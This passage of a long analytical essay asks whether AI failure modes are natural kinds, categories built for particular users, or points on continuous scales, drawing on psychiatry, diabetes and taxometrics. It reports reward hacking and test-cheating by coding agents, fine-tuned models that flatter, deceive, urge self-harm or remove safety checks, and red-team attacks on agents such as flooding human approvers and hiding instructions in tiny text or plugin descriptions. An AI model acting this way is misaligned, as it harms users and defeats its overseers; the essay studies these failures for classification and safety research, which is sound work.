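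If so, whether the network has failed depends on the standard. It did what it was trained to do, which was to predict labels from whatever in the picture helped, but it did not see what a person would see, as its designers also wanted. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether the patterns are proper objects for scientists to study or only artefacts of how these networks process data, as lens flare is an artefact of a camera. If the patterns are real features of cats, a network that uses them may be detecting something that people miss. If they are artefacts, the misreading is easier to call an error, though a consistent artefact can still inform someone who understands how it arises.

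Adversarial examples might be a natural kind whichever answer is right. Ilyas and colleagues thought their account also explained why an image that fools one network often fools another trained separately, since both networks would have learned the same patterns. A realist looks for a shared cause that supports predictions about new models, and this cause does not depend on whether we call the result a failure. Adversarial examples resemble the dandelion in this respect.

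Siva Kumar and colleagues instead divide these inputs by where they came from. Noise that an attacker adds to an image is a "perturbation attack", and printed eyewear that fools a face recognition system is an "adversarial example in the physical domain". If the model misreads an image nobody tampered with, the case falls under "natural adversarial examples", or under "common corruption" if the cause is something like fog or a tilted camera. The model could make the same mistake for the same internal reason in all four cases, but the division makes sense for readers who need to know whether to look for an attacker.

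### Taxonomies made for different users

Siva Kumar worked at Microsoft, which developed the 2019 taxonomy with researchers at Harvard. In 2025 Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, published another taxonomy, for AI agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, sets it out in full, and Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains who should use it.

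| | 2019 taxonomy | 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Machine learning systems in general | AI agents |
| Intended readers | Software developers, security incident responders, lawyers, policymakers | Engineers, security and safety professionals, governance and risk professionals |
| Main division | Intentional or unintended | Security or safety |
| Other divisions | For attacks: what they compromise, what the attacker must know, whether the attacker violates access rules | Novel or existing |
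| Failure modes | 17 (11 intentional, 6 unintended) | 27 (10 novel, 17 existing) |

Some divisions in the 2019 list make little sense unless the list is meant partly for lawyers. In "model inversion", an attacker recovers private information from a model by sending it carefully chosen queries. In a separate category, a malicious provider recovers a customer's training data by querying the model that the customer uses. Both attacks breach confidentiality, and an engineer who wanted to stop models from leaking training data might well merge them. Siva Kumar and colleagues separate them because the first attacker uses the system as any customer could, while the second abuses a position of trust. That difference may determine whether the attacker has broken a law on unauthorised access. By their count, only four of the eleven kinds of attack violate the traditional notion of access.

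Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its development process because of the taxonomy, giving engineers who build machine learning systems a list of threats to check before release and incident responders a standard way to classify vulnerabilities. This is evidence that the categories were useful to Microsoft, but not that they correspond to separate mechanisms.

The 2025 taxonomy can classify an event differently from the 2019 scheme. Suppose an agent with access to files it doesn't need mistakenly emails a private one to a stranger. Under the 2019 scheme, this failure is unintended because no attacker is involved. In the 2025 taxonomy, Bryan and colleagues define a security failure by its result, a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, and they list "incorrect permissions" as one. Someone who investigates attacks needs to know about intent, but the distinction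 is less useful to someone designing an agent, who has to keep the file private whether the threat is an attack or a mistake.

The division into novel and existing failures depends even more on its readers. A failure is novel if it is unique to agents and nobody has observed it in other generative AI systems, as when an attacker tampers with the messages between two agents. An engineer who has already secured a chatbot can use this division to see what risks an agent adds. The division doesn't describe how a failure works, and a novel category would no longer be novel if someone observed the failure in an ordinary chatbot. The scope of the list also depends on its subject. Reward hacking is the first unintended failure in the 2019 list but has no entry of its own in the 2025 list. Bryan and colleagues leave out failures that agents inherit from the underlying models unless being an agent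 adds something new.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes seven categories that the red team added that year. Some respond to new technology. For example, agents that operate a computer through its screen can be misled by instructions in text too small for a person to read. The team created another category, "goal hijacking", by dividing an old one more finely. The first version of the taxonomy covered attackers who compromise an agent, but did not sufficiently separate the means of doing so from the aim of redirecting the agent's goal. An attacker can sometimes redirect the goal without fully compromising the agent, so a team that tested only for compromise might miss the attack.

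Microsoft gave "capability disclosure" its own category only for agents, because a leak from an agent has different consequences. The term covers a system revealing details such as the names of its tools or the structure of its instructions. The leak may work the same way in a simple chatbot and an agent, but a chatbot that leaks its instructions mostly damages the company's reputation, while an agent that leaks the same sort of detail can show an attacker how to take the next step.

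The red team's purpose determined what it looked for, but not what its attacks would find. Microsoft says that a year of attacks on working agents confirmed some of the predictions behind the first version of its list and falsified others. The attackers most consistently exploited a weakness that the first version already included, which was that they could get around the human who is supposed to approve an agent's actions, for example by sending so many requests for approval that people stopped reading them. The attacks gave Microsoft a reason to revise its list, which they could not have done if every way of dividing failures were equally good.

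A taxonomy can suit one task but not another. The 2026 version has one category for compromised components that an agent takes from outside suppliers and another for abuse of plugins. A plugin whose description contains hidden instructions seems to belong in both. Microsoft recommends going through the list and asking whether each failure could happen in a given system. The overlap does little harm to an engineer who does this, because at worst the engineer considers the same plugin twice. But a regulator who added up incidents by category would count an incident involving that plugin twice and overstate the total.

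Engineers who want to repair a particular system may need different categories again. The program that Cemri and colleagues built to derive failure categories sorts them along three axes, according to where the remedy applies. Failures on the first axis call for repairs to the software that coordinates the agents, those on the second for a change to one agent's role, and those on the third for more knowledge of the task. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), which presents another automatic method, also denies that there is a single canonical taxonomy, and says that different ways of clustering the same data may give complementary views. Both positions leave room for correction. If engineers put a failure on the second axis, but supplying a missing fact fixes it and rewriting the agent's role does not, they have misclassified it by the taxonomy's own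 standard.

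## The view that failures differ by degree

The third position is that failures lie on continuous scales, or dimensions, and that people create failure categories by marking off parts of those scales. The usual comparison is with hypertension. Blood pressure varies continuously, with no gap between patients and everyone else, and the risk of a stroke rises with it. In 2017 the main American guideline lowered the threshold from 140/90 to 130/80, so millions more people met the definition of hypertension even though their blood pressure had not changed.

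Published rates of AI failure can change in the same way, as Claude Code's reward hacking rate did when Gabor and colleagues included partial solutions. On the dimensional view, a lookup table, a fixed guess for large inputs and a genuine but incomplete program differ in how much of the real work each one does. The number of failure modes among them therefore depends on where researchers draw the lines, as it would if they sorted people into groups by height.

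This position leaves less to human choice than the purpose view does. A doctor can move the threshold for hypertension but can't decide which of two patients has the higher blood pressure. Only the threshold depends on purpose, and some thresholds are still better than others, for instance because treatment does more good than harm above them.

A continuous cause can produce a sharp boundary, as when water cools gradually but freezes at 0°C. Someone who thinks some failures differ only by degree must therefore show both that a scale underlies them and that nothing changes abruptly along it.

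### Dimensions of mental illness

Psychiatric researchers have developed this position furthest. The DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis, lists disorders that a patient either has or does not have. A consortium has proposed replacing these categories with scales, in a system called the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP).

HiTOP's lowest level has more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness, according to *New diagnosis in psychiatry*. Subfactors, such as fear and distress, are above these, followed by six broad spectra. For example, the internalizing spectrum includes fear and distress, while the detachment spectrum covers extreme introversion. *Examining the role of personality functioning in a hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology* describes a further level of three superspectra, each of which joins two spectra. The top level is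 a general factor for whatever all mental illness has in common. As *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* explains, a patient gets a profile of severity instead of a diagnosis that is present or absent.

Researchers build these levels by factor analysis, which starts from correlations. Suppose people who report low mood also tend to report worry and poor sleep. The researcher assumes that an unobserved quantity, called a factor, contributes to all three, and estimates each symptom's loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If low mood has a loading of 0.8 and worry 0.7, and the factor accounts for the whole connection between them, the two symptoms should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. If one factor isn't enough, the researcher adds a second, and so on. The factors usually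 correlate too, so the researcher can analyse them in the same way to obtain the broader level above.

The hierarchy could also explain comorbidity, which is when one patient meets the criteria for several disorders. Under the DSM-5, someone with depression and an anxiety disorder has two illnesses, but under HiTOP the same person may have a high score on the one spectrum that includes both. Similarly, a language model that flatters users and invents sources might score high on one scale rather than have two separate failure modes.

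When researchers group symptoms that occur together, the groups can cut across familiar categories. *Using dimensionality-reduction techniques to understand the organization of psychotic symptoms* compared people with long-lasting psychotic illness and people in a first episode. The symptoms were organised in much the same way in both samples, but dividing them into hallucinations and delusions did not seem to be the best way to group them. Dimensions can also predict outcomes better than diagnoses do. *Harnessing Clinical Psychiatric Data with an Electronic Assessment Tool (OPCRIT+)* reduced the symptoms of 876 hospital patients to six dimensions, including mania, depression and disorganisation. The dimensions predicted five clinical outcomes better than diagnosis did, and diagnosis predicted one better, though neither explained more than 28% of the variation in any outcome.

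However, factor analysis can't establish that there are no boundaries between kinds of failure, because it describes any pattern of correlations with continuous scales. For example, height correlates with depth of voice in a mixed group of men and women. Factor analysis will turn this correlation into a scale, even if most of it exists only because the group contains two sexes. Cluster analysis has the opposite fault, since it can divide cases into groups even when they form a continuum.

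### Meehl's test for a real boundary

The psychologist Paul Meehl suspected that a discrete group of people were vulnerable to schizophrenia, and he wanted a method that could show whether he was right or wrong. In the 1960s he and his colleagues began to develop taxometrics, a set of procedures for distinguishing a group with a real boundary, which statisticians call a *taxon*, from a dimension.

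The best-known procedure is MAXCOV, short for "maximum covariance". It needs three indicators, measurements that should differ between the supposed groups. *Taxometrics* (Ruscio, 2015) illustrates it with men and women, using height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues. The researcher sorts people by height, divides them into slices, and measures how strongly the other two indicators vary together (their covariance) within each slice. The shortest people are nearly all women and the tallest nearly all men, so at either end voice pitch barely predicts nonverbal sensitivity. In the middle, where the sexes are mixed, someone with a deep voice is probably a man and so will probably also differ from the women in nonverbal sensitivity, which is why the covariance peaks there.

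The height of the peak follows from algebra. Suppose that the lower group averages 0 on each of two indicators, the higher group averages 2 on each, and the indicators are uncorrelated within each group. If a share p of the cases in a slice belongs to the higher group, the slice averages 2p on each indicator.

To find the covariance, we multiply each case's distance from the average on one indicator by its distance on the other, and then average the products. Members of the higher group are on average 2(1 − p) above the slice's average on both indicators, so their products average 4(1 − p)². Members of the lower group are on average 2p below it on both, so theirs average 4p². Weighting the groups by their shares gives

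p × 4(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 4p² = 4p(1 − p).

| Share of the slice in the higher group (p) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0 |

A continuum gives no such peak. If a single trait influences all three indicators, people in the same slice have similar but not identical levels of the trait. These differences make the other two indicators vary together slightly. In the simplest case, the amount they vary together is the same in every slice, so the curve is flat.

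Real curves are ragged, and researchers used to judge them by eye. Since 2007 most have used the comparison curve fit index. They simulate two sets of data that resemble their own, one with a taxon and one with only a dimension, and measure which gives a curve closer to the real one. The index runs from 0 to 1. Values below 0.45 favour a dimension, those above 0.55 favour a taxon, and those in between are ambiguous.

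*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings made with this index, from 183 articles. Of these, 76% were clearly dimensional, 17% clearly taxonic and 8% ambiguous. None of the 17 subject areas showed overall support for taxa, and mental disorders were no more likely to be taxonic than normal personality differences were. The most plausible exceptions were alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. Most of the independent findings on each of these supported a taxon.

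By contrast, 58% of the older findings, which did not use the index, supported a taxon. Haslam and colleagues think many of these are spurious. So whether a disorder appeared to have a real boundary often depended on how researchers read the curve.

One of the six exceptions, autism, may be doubtful. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of conditions that begin in childhood. All five studies of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and both studies of language impairment supported a dimension rather than a distinct category. Most studies of autism supported a category, but many had recruited autistic people separately and merged them with a comparison group.

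Toffalini and colleagues simulated this in a population with one smoothly varying trait and no groups, where the top 1% received a diagnosis. They combined 1,000 people drawn from the whole population with 1,000 diagnosed people and ran the taxometric procedures. Across 1,000 repetitions, the index had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80, which is strong evidence for a taxon, even though the population had none. When they drew everyone from the general population instead, the median was 0.47, which is ambiguous. A common clustering method also gave misleading results on the combined samples.

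Researchers who study AI failures often collect data this way. A team might take 1,000 ordinary conversations, add 1,000 from a test set of attacks designed to make models misbehave, and find two well-separated groups of responses. The gap may exist only because the team didn't sample the milder attacks in between.

The five-to-one ratio also may not carry over to AI. Many psychological traits reflect a large number of genes and experiences, each with a small effect, and such influences tend to add up to a continuum. Some AI failures have a single cause that is either present or absent, like the fault in *FailureAtlas* that keeps a server's slots occupied after the work is done. The ratio is a reason to test for a boundary before assuming one, but it doesn't predict how often researchers will find one in software.

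### The dispute over type 2 diabetes

Even when cases form recognisable groups, continuous measurements may be more useful. In 2018 Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues used cluster analysis to propose five subgroups of diabetes in a Swedish cohort. *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features* lists the six variables they used: antibodies that indicate an immune attack on the pancreas, age at diagnosis, body mass index, average blood sugar, and estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance. People with the antibodies formed one cluster, and the other four subdivided type 2 diabetes. The clusters differed in how fast the disease progressed and the risk of complications.

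Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, rebuilt the five clusters with data on 4,351 people from a drug trial called ADOPT. They then asked whether a patient's cluster predicted outcomes better than a few ordinary measurements. The review *Type 2 Diabetes* gives the results:

| Outcome | Alternative to the clusters | Result |
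|---|---|---|
| Worsening blood sugar | Age at diagnosis | About as good |
| Time to chronic kidney disease | Kidney function at the start | Better |
| Response to drugs | Sex, age at diagnosis, body mass index and average blood sugar | Better |

Dennis and colleagues concluded that doctors should use particular measurements to predict particular outcomes instead of assigning patients to subgroups. The clusters replicated and differed in their outcomes, but the objection is that grouping patients this way discards information. Two patients diagnosed at 45 and 60 may be in the same cluster, and the cluster label doesn't record that difference.

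Diabetes could still have real subtypes despite this result. Even if a disease has two sharply separate forms, a measurement that also varies within each form can predict outcomes better than knowing which form a patient has. The cluster with antibodies has a distinct mechanism, so it would be strange to call it an arbitrary section of a scale. The evidence that the other four clusters are real subtypes is weaker. *Multi-omics subgroups associated with glycaemic deterioration in type 2 diabetes* grouped patients by molecular measurements and found, in one cohort, only a small overlap with the cluster for severe insulin resistance.

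The ARDS groups at least partly passed this kind of test, since they predicted how patients would respond to fluid and a severity score did not. But the groups were compared with only one summary score, whereas Dennis and colleagues chose a suitable measurement for each outcome. Someone who defends a category of AI failure should have to meet the same challenge. For example, they should have to show that the label "sycophantic model" predicts something that the rate at which a model abandons correct answers does not.

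### Dimensions in the behaviour of language models

Researchers have recently applied factor analysis to language models by treating the models as test-takers. The largest such study of safety tests, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), collected answers from 192 models to about 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks. Some questions were harmful requests that a model should refuse, some were harmless requests that looked harmful, and others tested truthfulness.

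They first estimated where each model stood on each benchmark. In their method, the probability that a model gives the safe answer to a question is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's position on the scale, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates models. A model whose position equals the difficulty gives the safe answer half the time. If a is 2, a model one unit higher does so 88% of the time, but if a is 0.5 it does so only 62% of the time.

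Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on the eight positions for the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model can raise its score on some safety benchmarks by becoming less helpful.

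The third factor is less certain. Some statistical criteria favoured three factors and others two, and the researchers treat as robust only the conclusion that there are at least two. They also say the factor names summarise which benchmarks went together and may not describe validated traits. Two benchmarks define contextual harm, and they are the only two of the eight scored by matching strings of text, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

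*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) concluded instead that safety has one dimension. Its main evidence is that the largest eigenvalue, a measure of how much variation a factor captures, was 7.37 times the second largest. The two results are compatible, because this study used MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and testing only whether models refuse harmful requests cannot show that truthfulness is a separate dimension.

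Tests of ability show a stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across ten benchmarks and 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found one across five benchmarks, but with only 19 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also found a general factor, though up to three components were larger than random data would produce.

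| Analysis | Subject of the tests | Variance that one factor or component explains | Dimensions retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Safety | 47% | 3 (at least 2 robust) |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Ability | Almost 70% | 3 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | Ability | 75% | 1 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | Ability | 90% | 1 |

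The percentages are not strictly comparable, because they depend on which tests the researchers included, but they suggest that models differ much more in overall ability than in any overall tendency to be safe. Other evidence supports this. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), about 59% of the variance in safety scores came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, although the analysis covered only five models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where general language ability was higher (r = −0.47). The correlation almost vanished (r = −0.03) after the researchers removed the average differences between models and languages.

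None of this shows that failures differ only by degree. The method places each model on a continuous scale, so it assumes continuous variation from the start. It also describes differences between models, not between failures. The share of residents with measles varies by degree from town to town, even though measles is a distinct disease. Likewise, models could vary smoothly in how often they hallucinate even if hallucination were a sharply bounded kind.

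The dimensional view can also apply to a single failure mode. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes to analyze sycophancy as a combination of more basic traits inside the model. If that worked, "sycophancy" would name certain combinations of scores on several scales. But it would require evidence that models have these traits. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, point out that giving personality questionnaires to language models assumes that the traits exist in the models and that tools designed for humans can measure them.

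No one appears to have published a taxometric test of AI failures. The closest work is *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), which found that six language models' representations of numbers are distorted wherever the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100. This shows that models can have internal boundaries, but the study was not a taxometric test, and the boundaries it found are not failures.

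A proper test would probably have to compare failure events rather than models, because there are too few models. The median sample in the studies that Haslam and colleagues collected was about 965, and models from the same company are often closely related. Coding agents can produce thousands of runs. Researchers could measure how much of each program consists of stored answers, how far its score drops on hidden tests, and how often the agent tampers with files it should leave alone. They would need to include ordinary and borderline runs as well as blatant cheating. A peak in the covariance between these measures would suggest a real line between cheating and poor work, while a flat curve would support the spectrum that Zhao and colleagues describe.

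### Rotating and splitting dimensions

Replacing categories with dimensions still leaves people a choice, because more than one set of dimensions can fit the same correlations. Suppose model X refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones. We can rate each model on strictness about harmful requests and strictness about harmless ones, and X is higher on both. Or we can use the average of the two rates, which measures readiness to refuse, and the gap between them, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. X's average is then 60% and Y's is 30%, but both have a gap of 60 percentage points.

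Like the two sets of questions in the ugly duckling example, the two pairs of scales carry the same information, but the models differ on both scales of the first pair and on only one of the second. Statisticians call such a change of scales a rotation. In factor analysis, rotated factors reproduce the observed correlations equally well, so researchers cannot tell from the data alone which set is right. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a rotation that lets factors correlate, and refusal strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65. Other researchers could have kept the factors uncorrelated, or treated these two as parts of a broader factor, as HiTOP does with its spectra.

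Dimensions can also be split. HiTOP ranges from one general factor to more than 100 narrow scales, and *Using dimensionality-reduction techniques to understand the organization of psychotic symptoms* notes that earlier studies disagreed about how many factors best describe psychotic symptoms. Studies of language models also disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one analysis that found three factors among 29 models and another in which a general factor explained 66% of the variance.

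Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried one to four dimensions on the individual questions. Each added dimension improved predictions for models left out of the fitting, but by less than the one before. One criterion that penalises complexity favoured two dimensions, while a comparison with shuffled data allowed as many as 22, which the researchers consider too high. The choice of how many to use depends partly on how much accuracy another dimension must add to justify including it.

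Here too, causes could give a reason to prefer one set of scales. If engineers found one change that made a model refuse more requests of every kind, and another that only improved its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, that would favour the second pair.

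## Whether failures with one name share a mechanism inside the model

Realists expect that if a failure mode is a natural kind, its failures come from the same process inside the model. Researchers can test for a shared process more directly in a language model than doctors can in most patients, because they can record the numbers the model computes, change some of them, and ask the same question again.

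### Finding a direction and steering along it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and revises them in a series of layers. To see how a model represents flattery, researchers record its activations for responses that flatter the user and responses that don't. They average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a *direction* in the space of possible activations.

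Suppose there were only two numbers, and they averaged (1, 1) for ordinary responses, (1, 4) for flattering ones and (3, 1) for responses that agree with a user's false claim. Subtracting the ordinary average would give a direction of (0, 3) for flattery and (2, 0) for agreement with false claims.

So far this is only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering. If the model flatters more when they add the direction and less when they subtract it, the direction probably helps produce the flattery. They then check whether other behaviours have changed. In the example, adding (0, 3) doesn't change the first number, so the model should flatter more without agreeing with more falsehoods. If both behaviours relied on one mechanism, steering one should change the other too.

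Anthropic's persona vectors method (2025) automates the first step. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language, and engineers can use the resulting vector to monitor or suppress the trait without retraining the model. But finding a vector for "sycophancy" does not show that sycophancy is one thing, because the same procedure might well produce a vector for two unrelated traits joined by "or", such as "flatters users or uses many semicolons".

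A different tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks activations down into a very large number of *features*, without starting from a named behaviour. Only a few features are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

### Many failures from one narrow kind of training

The best evidence that different failures can share a cause is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and again in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned (gave extra training to) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions that it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. According to *Re-Emergent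 Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code. It also did not appear when the insecure code was framed as educational, so the insecure code cannot be the whole cause.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the mechanism. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each time the model also misbehaved outside that field. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

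They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They took 1,000 features that had become more active, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour. They called the strongest one the "toxic persona" because it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

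Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model imitate villains more, because villains are likely to give bad advice. Villains also behave badly in other ways, so the model starts to do so too. This kind of shared cause could explain why the properties in a cluster occur together.

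Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result using differences between averages. According to Wang and colleagues, a direction found in one model made an aligned model misbehave, and removing it from many different misaligned models improved them. This transfer between models matters most for the realist, but the same method also found separate directions for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

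The ten features OpenAI found also had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. So there may be several related mechanisms rather than one.

Training on reward hacking has had mixed results. Domingues and colleagues list a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic among those that produced emergent misalignment this way. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on software tests and found no misbehaviour on their main evaluation, but the model more often removed safety checks, invented facts about events after its training, and gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. The toxic persona feature had also become more active.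 Steering with it increased the first two failures but not the confident answers, while steering with a feature for deception increased all three.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights. Each model completed 240 sentences, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would go after them with a gun.

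GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, but only two of the 12 public models did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one. In five of those seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task but before it became misaligned. A model can therefore learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

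Domingues and colleagues tested eight public models on 13 training sets and found that most of the models became misaligned. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced no misbehaviour on Betley's eight original questions, while some other training sets produced a lot. Insecure code may be a weak trigger of misalignment in public models.

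Domingues and colleagues also measured eight failures separately, with 3,202 test items. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a rise in failure rate from 60% to 80% is a change of 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining 40 points. The table gives the average changes for four failures in five of the models.

| Model | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception | Dangerous content |
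|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

If one mechanism produced all four failures, we would expect them to rise together. They did in Ministral, but Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive and hardly changed otherwise. The deception figures need care because the models already deceived in 46–70% of cases before fine-tuning. A change of 0.425 from a starting rate of 60%, for example, would be 17 percentage points.

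The failures were not independent either. A model's rate of misbehaviour on Betley's eight questions correlated strongly (0.84) with its average change across the eight failures. But among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one failure. Models seem to have a general tendency to misbehave, along with narrower tendencies that vary from model to model, much as HiTOP has a general factor above its narrower dimensions. Each combination of model and training set had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

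The evidence on mechanisms is also mixed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended on minor properties of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why misaligned models had seemed to recover after a few good examples. The study also found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. By contrast, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four public models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal.

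The persona account is therefore plausible for some models, but Domingues and colleagues describe rival explanations. Misbehaviour might spread because of the intent implied by the training data, or because of the training process itself. Each account is based on different models and data, so no one has yet tested them against each other.

### Separating kinds of sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether sycophancy has several mechanisms, unlike the persona research, which looks for one mechanism behind failures with different names. The paper studies sycophantic agreement, in which a model accepts a user's false claim, and sycophantic praise, such as telling the user "You are brilliant". It compares both with genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true.

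For instance, a user might say that 18 − 12 is 5 and ask what the model thinks. The study used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that ignorance alone would not explain a wrong answer. Across nine sets of arithmetic and factual questions, the study varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response contained praise.

The cosine between two directions measures how similar they are, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the model Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers but about 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both in every layer. So the model at first represents agreement in general, then separates agreement with truths from agreement with falsehoods, even though it visibly does the same thing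 in both cases, which is to repeat the user's answer.

The causal evidence comes from steering. The table shows how much steering along each direction changed the corresponding behaviour, in percentage points averaged over the layers, with the largest effect on another behaviour in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.63 (1.02) | 8.67 (0.40) | 9.34 (0.42) |
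| Qwen3-4B | 10.40 (1.51) | 4.13 (0.24) | 3.86 (0.00) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.09 (0.55) | 7.55 (2.20) | 38.75 (7.89) |

The separation was less clean on harder questions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport, but steering towards sycophantic agreement still changed that behaviour at least 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. An engineer who stops a model from accepting false claims therefore can't assume it will also flatter less.

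Vennemeyer and colleagues added praise to the responses independently of whether the model agreed. Their data can therefore show that agreement and praise can be separated, but not how often the same model does both. The paper also leaves open how sycophantic agreement relates to dishonesty in general, so its direction for sycophantic agreement might partly represent saying something false.

A realist could also look for the shared cause in training. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can amplify sycophantic tendencies. If people rate both agreement and praise highly, that training could produce both. Boyd's theory allows such a cause. A developer could then reduce both failures by changing the ratings, though someone who has only the finished model may need to fix each one separately.

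### Hallucination in ignorance and despite knowledge

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucination in a similar way, separating cases where the model does not hold the correct answer from cases where it does and still answers wrongly. The second type was common across models and datasets, and distinguishing the two helped with mitigation. A search tool, for instance, may supply a missing fact, but there is less reason to expect it to help a model that already has the fact and doesn't use it. Simhi and colleagues also found that different models hallucinate on different examples, so a detector may need examples from the model it will monitor.

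A later paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), argues that most tests count wrong answers but don't measure whether the model expressed suitable uncertainty. It also distinguishes gaps in factual knowledge from outdated knowledge, and tests separately whether a model invents a value missing from a document. These distinctions concern behaviour and the type of question, so they don't by themselves show that the mechanisms differ.

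Dividing hallucinations by mechanism might move some of them into another category. Vennemeyer and colleagues count it as sycophantic agreement when a model accepts that 18 − 12 is 5 although it can work out the correct answer. This also fits the definition of a hallucination despite knowledge, but it may have more in common with other cases of giving in to users than with an invented date in the biography of someone the model has no information about.

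### Whether a remedy for one failure helps with another

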